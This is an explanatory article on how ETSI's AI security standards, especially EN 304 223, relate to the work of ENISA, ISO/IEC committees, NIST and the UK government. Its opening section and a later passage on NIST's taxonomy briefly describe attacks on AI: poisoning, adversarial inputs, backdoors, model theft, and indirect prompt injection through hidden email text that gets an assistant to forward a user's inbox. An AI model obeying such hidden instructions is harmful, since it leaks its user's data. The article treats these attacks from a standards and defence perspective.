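# How ETSI's work on AI security relates to ENISA, ISO/IEC, NIST and the UK government

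## The bodies that write about AI security and how their documents are connected

AI security is the protection of AI models and systems, and their data, against attack. It is a part of cybersecurity, but it also deals with some attacks specific to AI, because a model learns its behaviour from data and responds to inputs that strangers can write. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data. A spammer, for example, can add enough mislabelled messages to a spam filter's training set that the filter lets spam through. An adversarial input has been changed slightly and deliberately to make a model misread it, as when a few stickers on a stop sign lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. Model theft means copying a model without permission, for instance by sending thousands of questions to a paid service and training a rival model on the answers. Indirect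 prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will process for its user. An assistant summarising an inbox may follow instructions hidden in white text in one email and forward the other emails to the attacker.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has had a group on AI security since 2019, and in December 2025 it published a European Standard, EN 304 223, with baseline requirements for protecting AI models and systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, two international committees, a second European committee, a US institute and the UK government also write about the same attacks. In ETSI's *Global Ecosystem* (2024), a draft survey of organisations active in AI security, the ETSI committee remarked that "insularity among these bodies is common". Whether that fairly describes ETSI and these other bodies depends on what they have exchanged, and some kinds of exchange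 count for much more than others.

### Who sits in each body

ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including large and small companies, research institutes, universities and governments. Delegates speak for the member that sent them, not for a country, as ETSI (2025) noted in an analysis of the EU's AI Act. Four members are enough to propose a new piece of work, and anyone can download the finished documents for free.

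ETSI's group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) began as an Industry Specification Group, a format that ETSI can set up quickly, and became a Technical Committee in December 2023. The change allowed it to produce European Standards, which ETSI develops in technical committees. Besides the defence of AI systems against attack, ETSI's page *TC SAI* lists three other areas of work, which are attacks that use AI, AI as a tool for defenders, and the wider safety of society.

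Companies and agencies write the text at ETSI, but national standards organisations decide whether it becomes a European Standard. ETSI's *Standards making process* sets out the procedure. Once the committee has approved a draft, the national organisations consult within their countries and cast votes, which ETSI weights by country. The draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes favour it. If the committee then makes minor changes in response to technical comments, the national organisations vote again.

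The two international committees work on a national basis from the start. Both are subcommittees of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, which are the main international standards organisations outside telecommunications. SC 42 covers artificial intelligence, and SC 27 covers information security and privacy. According to ISO, SC 42 was founded in 2017 and the American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat, while SC 27 was founded in 1989 and Germany's DIN runs its secretariat. AI security falls between their two subjects, and neither subcommittee is devoted to it.

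The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and SC 27 are national standards bodies. An early SC 42 list has 22 participating members, including BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States, and 14 observers. SC 27 is older and larger. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC1 SC27 Business Plan 2022* (2023) lists 49 participating members and 32 observers in 2021, up from 18 participating members in 1990. SC 27's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security in an organisation. ISO and IEC usually sell their documents. A government department has to go through its national body to influence either committee, but it can join ETSI directly.

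CEN and CENELEC are the other two standards organisations that the EU recognises. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards that the European Commission has requested for the AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time, wrote in his slides *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* (2025) that it had about 200 experts from some 25 countries, with more than 1,000 others at national level. He also wrote that its cybersecurity working group was collaborating with ETSI, ENISA and JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity.

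ENISA is the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, not a standards body. Its board is made up of representatives of the member states and the Commission. Its staff publish non-binding reports, often with help from outside experts. ENISA also prepares certification schemes, under which companies can have products assessed. A scheme has legal force only once the Commission adopts it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It publishes free guidance on AI risks and on attacks against AI, which is voluntary for companies. The US member of ISO is ANSI, a private organisation, rather than NIST.

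The UK government bodies that write about AI security are the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC issued non-binding guidelines for secure AI development jointly with the US agency CISA and 21 other national agencies. In early 2025, DSIT published the UK Code, a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI.

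### From report to harmonised standard

The same sentence about data poisoning can carry very different weight in different types of document. The table lists these types from weakest to strongest, based on ETSI's *Understanding standards* and its account of the approval process.

| Type of document | Who approves it at ETSI | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The group or committee that drafted it | Explains a subject; contains no requirements |
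| Technical specification | The committee that drafted it | Contains requirements, but countries need not adopt them |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards organisations, by weighted vote | Contains requirements; countries turn it into national standards |
| Harmonised standard | National standards bodies of EU member states, before the Commission cites it | Compliance gives a presumption of conformity with an EU law |

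Compliance is voluntary at every level. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A contract or a separate law can still make a standard binding, and a large customer can have much the same effect by asking for it in a tender.

The last two rows of the table differ the most. EN 304 223 started as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard within the year, but ETSI cannot turn a European Standard into a harmonised one by further voting. The Commission must request the standard and then, if satisfied with the result, cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, whereas one that follows an uncited European Standard has to show this itself.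 This presumption of conformity starts with the citation, even though the regulation uses the word "harmonised" for any European Standard written in response to a Commission request, while ETSI uses it only for those already cited.

Since a 2022 amendment, only national standardisation bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request, which work items to open in response and whether to adopt the resulting document. ETSI reserves those votes for bodies from EU member states. British organisations can still help to draft such a document at ETSI, but BSI cannot vote on it.

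This order may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the one from 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, under conditions, and would let interim documents support a claim of conformity while the full standard is being prepared. Either change could give a specification some of the weight that only harmonised standards have now. The proposal would also guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. It is still before the European Parliament and the Council.

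### What "international" means in EU law

ETSI describes its standards as globally applicable, and it headlined its announcement of EN 304 223 "world-leading standard for securing AI". But the EU's 2012 regulation reserves the term "international standard" for standards from ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It lists ETSI as a European organisation, regardless of how many of its members come from elsewhere.

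Article 40 of the AI Act directs those who write standards for it to take existing international standards into account. ETSI considered whether this covered SAI's publications, but conceded that Europe's definition of an international standard is "quite restrictive" and pointed instead to the aim of having European standards adopted around the world. JTC 21 is therefore legally required to consider an SC 42 standard on AI security, but not an ETSI specification on the same attack. ETSI's specifications may still have international reach, since they are free and a company in Japan or Brazil can use them. Because the law does not give them international status, evidence of that reach would have to come from companies and governments that have adopted them.

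### How one body's work enters another's

The most common and weakest link between these documents is the informative reference, a source listed because the drafters found it useful. In ETSI's standard wording, such references may help the reader but "are not required for conformance". The draft *Global Ecosystem* survey lists a DSIT code of practice, the joint NCSC and CISA guidelines and two NIST papers as informative references. This shows little more than that somebody at ETSI knew of them. Sometimes the connection is closer, but only a comparison of the texts will show this. For example, the same draft takes its first definition of artificial intelligence from the NCSC guidelines. It then gives eight others, including one from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard, and one from the European Parliament's text of the AI Act, without adopting a single definition.

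A normative reference is a much stronger tie, because anyone who wants to comply with the citing document must also follow the cited one. If the reference names a particular edition, only that edition applies. Otherwise the latest edition applies, so the body that revises the cited document also changes what the citing standard requires. Reports have no normative references because they contain no requirements.

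People also carry ideas between bodies. An engineer may take part in SAI for an employer and in JTC 21 through a national standards body, and a government official may draft a national code and then edit the corresponding text at ETSI. This shared authorship needs no agreement between the organisations and can be very effective, but it is hard to document from outside. A name on two lists does not establish that anything passed from one text to the other, though the evidence is stronger when the texts also match.

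ETSI and JTC 21 have a formal version of this, known as Mode 4. ETSI explained that it can nominate experts to attend related JTC 21 meetings under Mode 4, and that JTC 21 can send its own experts to ETSI. Hallensleben described ETSI's contribution under Mode 4 as input and said that the national standards bodies make the decisions. The existence of the arrangement doesn't show how many experts have used it or what effect they had.

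Closer cooperation is possible under the Basic Cooperation Agreement that ETSI has had with CEN and CENELEC since 1990. ETSI's *Cooperation between the European Standards Organisations (ESO)* mentions joint technical committees as one option. CEN and CENELEC formed a joint committee on AI without ETSI. ETSI's *Partnership Agreements View* (2024), the register entry for the current version of the agreement, lists twenty ETSI groups concerned, including the general cybersecurity committee but not SAI. This may only mean that the list had not yet been updated, since the SAI committee was then a few months old.

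Text can also pass from one body to another. ETSI has a procedure for adopting a partner organisation's published specification as a technical specification or technical report. Less formally, a member can bring a draft to a committee and open a work item based on it if three other members support it. This is a stronger link than any citation, because the receiving body publishes the text under its own name. It also becomes responsible for maintaining the text, and the two versions can then diverge.

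Two standing agreements make the adoption of texts between the international and European levels routine. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced two earlier ones, links IEC with CENELEC. *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations*, published by the German occupational safety commission KAN, describes both. Under the Vienna Agreement, two committees working on the same subject can exchange information, sit in on each other's meetings, or develop a standard together. In joint development, one committee leads, usually the one at ISO, and the other may send up to four observers. The public enquiry and the final vote then run in parallel in both organisations. If both votes succeed, the same text becomes an international and a European standard. If only one does, the two sides discuss whether to continue,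 and one of them may publish alone. IEC and CENELEC vote in parallel by default, without a special decision by the committees. According to CENELEC's *Development of Frankfurt Agreement deliverables*, however, the Frankfurt Agreement covers only full International Standards, not technical specifications or technical reports.

When ISO or IEC alone publishes a standard, each country can choose whether to adopt it. Once CEN or CENELEC has adopted the text, their members must publish it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. No other link between the bodies has this effect. ETSI is not part of either agreement under which CEN and CENELEC adopt ISO and IEC standards. An SC 42 or SC 27 standard on AI security can become a European Standard through JTC 21 without passing through SAI, but an ETSI text can influence JTC 21 only through citation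 or through the experts who attend under Mode 4.

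## 2019 to 2023: ETSI's first reports and ENISA's reviews

When ETSI founded its Industry Specification Group on AI security in 2019, the group had few standards to build on. Its chair, Alex Leadbeater, said when it released its first report that there was plenty of discussion of AI ethics but none of standards for securing AI, according to Land Mobile's *AI security group publishes first findings*. The group therefore began with reports, to establish what the threats were before anyone wrote rules about them. ENISA was working on the same question, and both published their first accounts of the threats in December 2020.

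### Two accounts of the same threats

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) divides the life of a machine learning system into eight stages, from collecting data to updating the finished model. At each stage, ETSI looked for threats to confidentiality (only authorised people can see information), integrity (the information is accurate and complete) and availability (the system works when people need it). ETSI found threats to all three in both training and deployment, but it found only the problems that any software has in the stages of designing the model and building its software.

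The report then describes four types of attack: poisoning, input attacks, reverse engineering and backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the model during training and triggers it later. For example, a face recognition system might admit anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses.

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) first sorts the things that need protection into six categories, including data, models and the people who work with them, then identifies 74 threats to them under eight headings. The headings come from ENISA's general list of cyber threats, and several involve no attacker, such as accidental damage, outages, disasters and legal action. ENISA's scheme therefore covers a flood that destroys a company's training data, which ETSI's excludes because it leaves out dangers common to all computer systems. ENISA's list suits an organisation that wants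 to assess all its risks, while ETSI's is more useful to an engineer who already knows how to secure ordinary software.

Because the reports came out in the same month, neither could easily have used the other. ETSI listed no ENISA document, although it listed a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. However, ETSI was an observer in the working group of outside experts that helped ENISA with its report. ENISA linked to the web page of the ETSI group and called the group's work "highly important", because few people had studied AI security in the context of standards. ENISA also promised to take stock of existing initiatives and avoid duplicating them.

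A few months after ENISA's report, ETSI (2021) announced its mitigation report, GR SAI 005, as a guide to defences against the threats identified in ENISA's threat landscape and in ETSI's own problem statement. The announcement also borrowed a sentence from ENISA almost unchanged, adding mitigations to ENISA's statement that a baseline for a common understanding of the threats would be key to the "widespread deployment and acceptance of AI systems and applications".

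ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (January 2022) shows no such connection. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, ETSI started work on it because there was no common understanding of what counted as an attack on AI. An ontology sets out the concepts in a field and the relations between them, such as "a threat agent enacts a threat". This one builds on ETSI's own method of risk analysis, which multiplies the impact of an attack by its likelihood. ETSI concluded that attackers who use AI mostly increase the likelihood. A stolen password does the same damage however the thief got it, but AI lets the thief send convincing emails to many more people.

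ETSI offered a simpler scheme for attacks on AI itself, in which an attacker tries to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong things. The ETSI report's reference list contains no ENISA documents, although ENISA had published its own taxonomy 13 months earlier, partly to promote shared terminology across the EU. By January 2022, ETSI and ENISA were each offering a vocabulary for others to use when describing the same attacks.

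### ENISA's review of the standards

In March 2023 ENISA followed its work on threats with a review of the standards that might address them. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) reviewed existing and planned standards to prepare for the AI Act, which was then a draft. They focused on standards that could become harmonised, and therefore on ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI, and mentioned NIST's work only briefly.

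Bezombes and colleagues distinguished between two senses of AI security. The narrow sense is protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against attack. The broad sense adds features that make a system trustworthy, including data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and transparency. They adopted the narrow sense but argued that the other features could not be ignored, since the two senses overlap in practice. For instance, a person who supervises an AI system to catch its ordinary mistakes may also be the first to notice an attack.

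ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) mainly argues that AI is in essence software, so what applies to software can also apply to AI, given suitable guidance. On this view, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, on information security, and ISO 9001, on quality management, already reduce many of the risks. For example, existing quality standards cover data manipulation but do not mention data poisoning, so a company may not realise that they apply to it. Guidance could explain that poisoning is a form of data manipulation and that the familiar controls help against it, at least partly.

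They conceded several limits to this argument. AI also depends on hardware and infrastructure, and some models are too opaque for the usual quality checks. An organisation also complies with ISO/IEC 27001 as a whole, not system by system. A hospital could hold a certificate for managing its information well and still use a scan-reading model that a few altered pixels can fool. To choose defences for that model, the hospital would need to analyse it.

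Some defences were also too immature to standardise, because research on adversarial inputs and poisoning was still very active and results were often hard to compare. The difficulty was greatest for systems that keep learning from new data while in use, because attackers can poison them easily and the data is hard to check in real time. This immaturity mattered because the draft AI Act required measures against both kinds of attack where appropriate.

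The review identified three main gaps in the standards themselves:

- **Traceability.** A model may combine data from many sources with components that other people built, and its developer needs to know where each part came from. The authors called this problem largely unaddressed in practice, although they also wrote that several standards and drafts covered it well. The gap was therefore more in application than in the texts.
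- **Metrics.** Reliable measurements can help a user notice an attack. If a spam filter that normally catches 98% of spam suddenly catches only 80%, someone may have tampered with it. The check works better against mass attacks than against an attacker who needs to get only one message through.
- **Testing.** A machine learning model accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can test them all, and a small change to an input can greatly change the output.

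The review also found no adequate standards for the competence of the people who would audit and certify AI systems. ETSI was already working on two of the three main gaps, the traceability of models and security testing. The review lists ETSI's reports on both as drafts in progress.

ETSI's threat ontology had given further reasons to doubt that ordinary software security would be enough. Testers can usually check conventional software's output against one correct answer, but small variations in a model's outputs may hide an attack. Removing the effect of malicious data can also require extensive retraining. Bezombes and colleagues made similar points about testing and opacity, so the disagreement was mostly about emphasis.

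### The charge of inconsistency

The review's best-known criticism is that almost all standards organisations had begun work on AI "with very little consistency among them". The review cited a survey by StandICT, a European project on ICT standards, that had found more than 250 documents and had probably missed many others. Rutkowski, in *AI Ecosystem and Critical Security Controls*, later counted more than 40 forums for the ETSI committee. These figures show how crowded the field was, but they do not measure how far the documents disagreed. Bezombes and colleagues acknowledged that they could hardly ever access the contents, especially of drafts, and so could judge the documents' relevance and maturity only from their titles.

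Their narrower warning, that cybersecurity committees and AI committees would write separate standards for the same property, has a firmer basis. For example, an AI committee might define robustness as coping with blurred or unusual images, while a security committee defined it as resisting images that an attacker had altered. A manufacturer could then pass one test and fail the other. The risk existed even within CEN-CENELEC, where JTC 13 handled security in the narrow sense and JTC 21 the broader features.

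Terminology was another problem, and the documents discussed so far bear this out. The table shows how three of them classify the same attacks.

| Attack | ETSI's problem statement | ETSI's threat ontology | Bezombes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers make a car misread a stop sign | Input attack, or evasion | Makes the model do the wrong thing | Evasion, against integrity |
| Mislabelled messages corrupt a spam filter's training data | Poisoning, against integrity or availability | Makes the model learn the wrong thing | Poisoning, against integrity |
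| Thousands of questions allow a rival to copy a model | Reverse engineering | Makes the model reveal the wrong thing | Oracle attack, against confidentiality |

The classifications are compatible, but a company that used one document to list its risks and another to choose its defences would have to translate between them. The review's first recommendation was therefore a common terminology for AI security, including a taxonomy of attacks. The review did not say which organisation should lead this work, though it noted that JTC 21 would base all its own work on ISO/IEC terms. Its fourth recommendation was for cybersecurity and AI committees to set up liaisons, so that standards on robustness, transparency and similar features would take account of attacks.

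They praised both ETSI's SAI group and JTC 21. They accepted that competition between the European bodies to develop standards was "to some extent inevitable" and warned only against "negative competition", which they did not define.

### Who wrote the review

The criticism came from people who knew the standards bodies well. Patrick Bezombes had co-chaired the CEN-CENELEC focus group on AI, which did the preparatory work for JTC 21. Scott Cadzow became chair of ETSI's new committee on AI security nine months after the review appeared. Stephan Brunessaux, of Airbus, had been a member of the ENISA working group that helped with the 2020 threat landscape. ENISA published the text as its own view after the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre had commented on it and an expert group had validated it.

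*AI and Cybersecurity* (Bezombes, 2021), a set of slides for a joint conference of ENISA and the European standards organisations, had already listed fragmentation, proliferation and overlap among the challenges for AI standards. Bezombes invited ENISA and ETSI's general cybersecurity committee to contribute to the CEN-CENELEC work, but did not name the SAI group. He also put a question mark after "Securing AI and data" in the list of subjects for the future joint committee, although ETSI had published on that subject by then.

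Criticism from insiders deserves some extra weight because they had seen the problem first-hand and gained little by publicising it, but they were less well placed to judge their own organisations. Authors with ties to both CEN-CENELEC and ETSI had good reason to praise both and to avoid saying which should take charge of terminology. Their call for more guidance and standards also meant more work for the bodies in which they were active. An outside reviewer might have asked whether both European efforts were needed.

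The shared authorship is still good evidence that the organisations were not completely insular, because people from rival organisations agreed on a single text. But the review did not use ETSI's reports closely. It relied on ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) and a paper by Germany's federal cybersecurity office for its list of attacks specific to AI, although ETSI's problem statement covered similar ground. It cited the problem statement for traditional attacks on hardware and software, which ETSI had largely excluded from that report.

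In June 2023 ENISA followed the review with a framework of good practices in three layers. The bottom layer covers general cybersecurity for the infrastructure that AI runs on, the middle layer covers measures specific to AI, and the top layer covers measures specific to a sector such as energy or health. These layers fit the review's argument that ordinary software security comes first and that AI needs additions to it.

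### From ISG SAI to TC SAI

The review also shows a reason for ETSI's group to change its status. One annex compares ETSI's work with the requirements of the draft AI Act. It lists 21 documents and projects, on subjects from consumer devices to network management, but none from the SAI group. This is probably because the annex covers technical reports, technical specifications and European Standards, whereas the SAI group, then an Industry Specification Group, had published only "group reports".

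The new Technical Committee, TC SAI, held its first meeting on 4 and 5 December 2023. *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (Cadzow, 2024) listed nine pieces of work that the committee had inherited and was revising, including the problem statement, the mitigation report and the threat ontology. New projects included a comparison of ETSI's work with the AI Act. The report on security testing, already a stable draft at the time of ENISA's review, was still unfinished.

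ETSI published the revised ontology in March 2025 as *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), now a technical specification. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow (2025) described its terminology as aligned with that of CEN and ISO. The review's first recommendation had called for this kind of result, and one of the review's authors was by then leading the committee responsible.

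TC SAI also acted on the idea of liaisons, and by February 2024 it had sent liaison statements, which are formal letters between committees, to JTC 21, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, "seeking collaboration on AI activity". In the same slides Cadzow, who had warned against negative competition eleven months earlier, wrote that TC SAI had the opportunity to lead on standards for Europe and beyond "and will take it".

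The slides record no replies, but the committee was then only two months old. In 2025, Hallensleben reported that JTC 21's cybersecurity group was collaborating with both ETSI and ENISA. It is unclear whether the letter prompted this, as the organisations already had other channels. ENISA's influence on ETSI is easier to trace, because EN 304 223 cites the agency's work.

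## 2023 to 2025: the UK Code becomes an ETSI standard, with NIST among its sources

EN 304 223 began as British government guidance. The NCSC and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, and DSIT turned them into a draft code of practice in May 2024. DSIT revised the draft after a public consultation and published the final UK Code in January 2025 as the basis for an ETSI standard.

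### From guidelines to code

The guidelines give advice on designing, developing, deploying and maintaining AI systems. DSIT said in the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* that it had based its draft on them. Several of the draft's principles kept the guidelines' headings word for word, including "Identify, track and protect your assets" and "Document your data, models and prompts".

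DSIT mainly added the structure of a standard, by assigning each action to a named role and marking it as a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). For example, if a hospital buys a model to analyse scans, the supplier is the Developer and the hospital is the System Operator. The final version of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires the supplier to provide security updates where possible and the hospital to keep logs.

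The consultation drew 123 responses and led to many changes. DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and renamed "data controllers" as "data custodians" because the first term already has a meaning in data protection law. It also changed several provisions, strengthening some and weakening others.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | UK Code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for end-users | Developers *should* provide it | System Operators *shall* provide it |
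| Logs | System Operators *should* log all inputs and outputs | System Operators *shall* log system and user actions |
| Cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether anyone has altered a model | Developers *should* record them | Developers *shall* release them with models they share |
| Restoring a system after an attack | System Operators *shall* be able to do this | System Operators *should* ensure that they can |
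| Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker | Evaluations *should* include it | No provision |

In its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT attributed most of these changes to feedback. It cut back the testing provisions partly because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. It described the provision on logs as "slightly amended", although a recommendation had become a requirement.

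Many respondents had asked for more detail, but DSIT kept the Code short and commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* to accompany it. According to the NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, the guide links detailed actions to examples of AI use. ETSI based its own guide, TR 104 128, on Sotiropoulos's.

### The dispute over a new code

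DSIT asked in a single question whether respondents agreed with its plan for a national code and a global standard at ETSI. Of the 116 who answered, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called respondents "overwhelmingly supportive" in a statement, *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security* (UK Parliament, 2025).

Some members of the trade association techUK agreed with the plan, but most of those who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code (techUK, 2024). They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, and only then to look for gaps. ENISA's review had made a similar argument a year earlier. techUK also warned that using the AI code together with DSIT's separate code for software vendors would take significant effort.

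The two results are compatible. DSIT counted responses, so an association representing many companies could count for no more than one individual. A company that wanted an international standard but no national code also couldn't say so in a yes-or-no answer. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory rules immediately. The 80% figure shows broad support for the plan, but not whether existing standards would have been enough.

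The figures are also a weak basis for a European Standard. Of the 72 organisations that disclosed the location of their headquarters, only 7% (about five) were based in Europe outside the UK.

BCS, the UK's professional body for IT, supported the ETSI route but wanted a mandatory code. Its *submission to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Penketh, 2024) recorded the views of two BCS experts. Steve Sands, who chaired the information security group, thought that established security principles would handle much of the problem, though not all. But Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, argued that engineers had an accepted baseline for securing a Windows server and none for a machine learning model, not even for types of model that are decades old.

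EN 304 223 does little to fill the gap Smith identified. One provision requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", without specifying how strong the attacks are or how often the system may fail. Engineers will need another source to determine whether a configuration is acceptable.

In its reply, DSIT acknowledged that some respondents wanted it to concentrate on other standards organisations or on American and EU initiatives. It said that it already took part in other standards bodies and would continue to, and that the world needed internationally agreed requirements. It preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. An ISO standard typically takes about three years.

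These are good reasons to choose ETSI over ISO/IEC, but they don't answer techUK's argument that the government should start with existing standards. DSIT's best answer, in the call for views, was that standards bodies had so far paid limited attention to baseline security requirements for AI. It also cited a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, of which 47% had no security practices specific to AI. But the survey is equally consistent with techUK's view that the problem was a shortage of awareness and skills. Advice wasn't scarce either, since Mindgard, a company DSIT had commissioned to review the literature, found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources.

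The UK's familiarity with ETSI was probably another reason for the choice. DSIT had named ETSI as the code's destination before the consultation opened, and the UK had led the work on an ETSI report about the security of AI data supply chains. An earlier British code, on internet-connected consumer devices, had also gone through ETSI, starting in 2018, and become EN 303 645.

### What changed at ETSI

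The April 2025 specification, TS 104 223, is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI (2025) announced it as having 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles", meaning the individual provisions. The UK Code has the same principles and provisions in the same order. The European Standard, also titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), keeps them all, and ETSI did not change any "should" in DSIT's text to "shall" in either document.

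ETSI's changes mostly made the UK Code usable outside the UK. ETSI changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and removed references to British data protection guidance and to DSIT's other codes. It also explained how the Code's roles relate to those in the AI Act, as Smith had suggested in the BCS response, and mapped the phases of the text to the AI life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989.

EN 304 223 still contains a few overlooked traces of its origin. Its definition of end-users says the group exists because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on the other groups, but the standard does not identify this code. Principle 5 contains two cross-references that resemble ones in DSIT's May 2024 draft but are missing from the published Code. ETSI's committee may therefore have worked partly from an older version, which would fit DSIT's original plan to submit the text in September 2024. One of the cross-references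 points to another clause for provisions on open source, but that clause has none.

These slips also remained after the national vote, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Hall, who worked at DSIT, wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the department had gathered British comments with BSI and the AI Standards Hub, including at an online session in November. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed. Its definitions and reference list match those in the September draft, which appears in the Slovenian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026).

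The NCSC's slides mention plans to consult CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC about the upgrade to a European Standard, to ensure alignment with the AI Act. The links to the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989 were already in the April specification, so any such consultation changed little in the text.

### The reference list

The two ETSI versions differ most clearly in their references. TS 104 223 listed 21 normative references. Taken literally, this meant that a company had to follow all of them to comply, including a software toolkit from Nvidia, a beta version of an OpenAI framework, and both the draft and final versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. EN 304 223 has no normative references, because ETSI moved all 21 to the informative list. None of the provisions had relied on them, so the change looks more like the correction of a mistake than a weakening of ETSI's links with the organisations that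 published them.

The informative list now has 25 entries. ETSI placed most of them at the start of the principles they relate to, so readers can count how often each one appears.

| Document listed in EN 304 223 | Principles that cite it |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 (all except 10, 11 and 13) |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | 7 (2, 3 and 5 to 9) |
| ENISA's 2023 framework of good practices | 4 (2, 3, 9 and 12) |
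| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, draft and final | 1 (principle 1) |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 1 (principle 3) |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 1 (principle 3) |

The most cited source is an open online guide from OWASP, a non-profit software security community, rather than a publication from a government or standards body. But the counts are weak evidence of what ETSI's committee read, because Mindgard compiled the original bibliography for DSIT and matched the publications to the principles, and the results were already in the draft of May 2024. Under principle 2, for example, ETSI lists the same organisations in the same order as that draft, except that Microsoft is missing. All four citations of ENISA and all seven of the NCSC were already in that draft. ENISA's citations therefore show that a contractor in Britain noticed an overlap with ENISA's framework, but they aren't evidence of an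 exchange between ENISA and ETSI.

More surprisingly, the list omits the UK Code, which supplied almost every provision, so anyone who relied on the list to trace the standard's history would be misled. Neither of ETSI's announcements mentions the Code either. ETSI's own earlier work on AI security is also missing, including the problem statement, the mitigation report, the threat ontology and the UK-led report on data supply chains, which is not cited even under the principle about supply chains. The only ETSI documents listed are two companions to the standard, TR 104 128 and TS 104 216, the latter of which explains how to check a system against the provisions.

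### NIST's taxonomy and its newer work

NIST AI 100-2, cited under principle 3, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It first separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, making it give wrong answers or extracting private information. It also considers the access the attacker needs. The stickers on a stop sign, for example, attack the integrity of a predictive system, and the attacker needs to control only what the camera sees. Copying a model by sending it thousands of queries is an attack on privacy that requires only the ability to send them.

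A taxonomy helps engineers check for attacks they have overlooked, but it contains no requirements to comply with. EN 304 223 is a list of requirements, and a single requirement may protect against many attacks. For example, the standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of its 72 provisions do. Protection against it comes partly from a general requirement to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. An email assistant without permission to send messages cannot forward an inbox, even if an attacker hides instructions to do so in one of the emails.

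Principle 3 of the ETSI standard overlaps with NIST's taxonomy because it requires organisations to analyse the threats to their systems. Its first provision recommends that the analysis cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The standard does not define the term, so a reader would need something like NIST's taxonomy to understand the provision. The taxonomy may therefore be more useful than its single citation suggests. ETSI did not adopt its vocabulary, though, and took the definition of data poisoning from the UK Code's glossary.

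ETSI cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, although NIST published a new one in March 2025, a month before TS 104 223 and nine months before the European Standard. The new edition reorganised and expanded the part on generative AI and added a discussion of AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages. One of its new co-authors, Xander Davies, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT, the department that wrote the Code. Because ETSI's reference to the taxonomy is informative, companies can use the newer edition.

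The citations in EN 304 223 show influence only from NIST to ETSI. NIST has since started to write more practical guidance. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In December 2025, the month in which ETSI adopted its standard, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Like EN 304 223, the profile covers the protection of AI systems. It also covers two subjects outside the ETSI standard, the use of AI in cyber defence and attacks that use AI.

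### The UK and the standard since publication

ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January 2026, along with plans for a report that would apply it to generative AI and cover deepfakes and copyright. National bodies had until 30 September to publish the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Slovenia's national body did so on 6 January.

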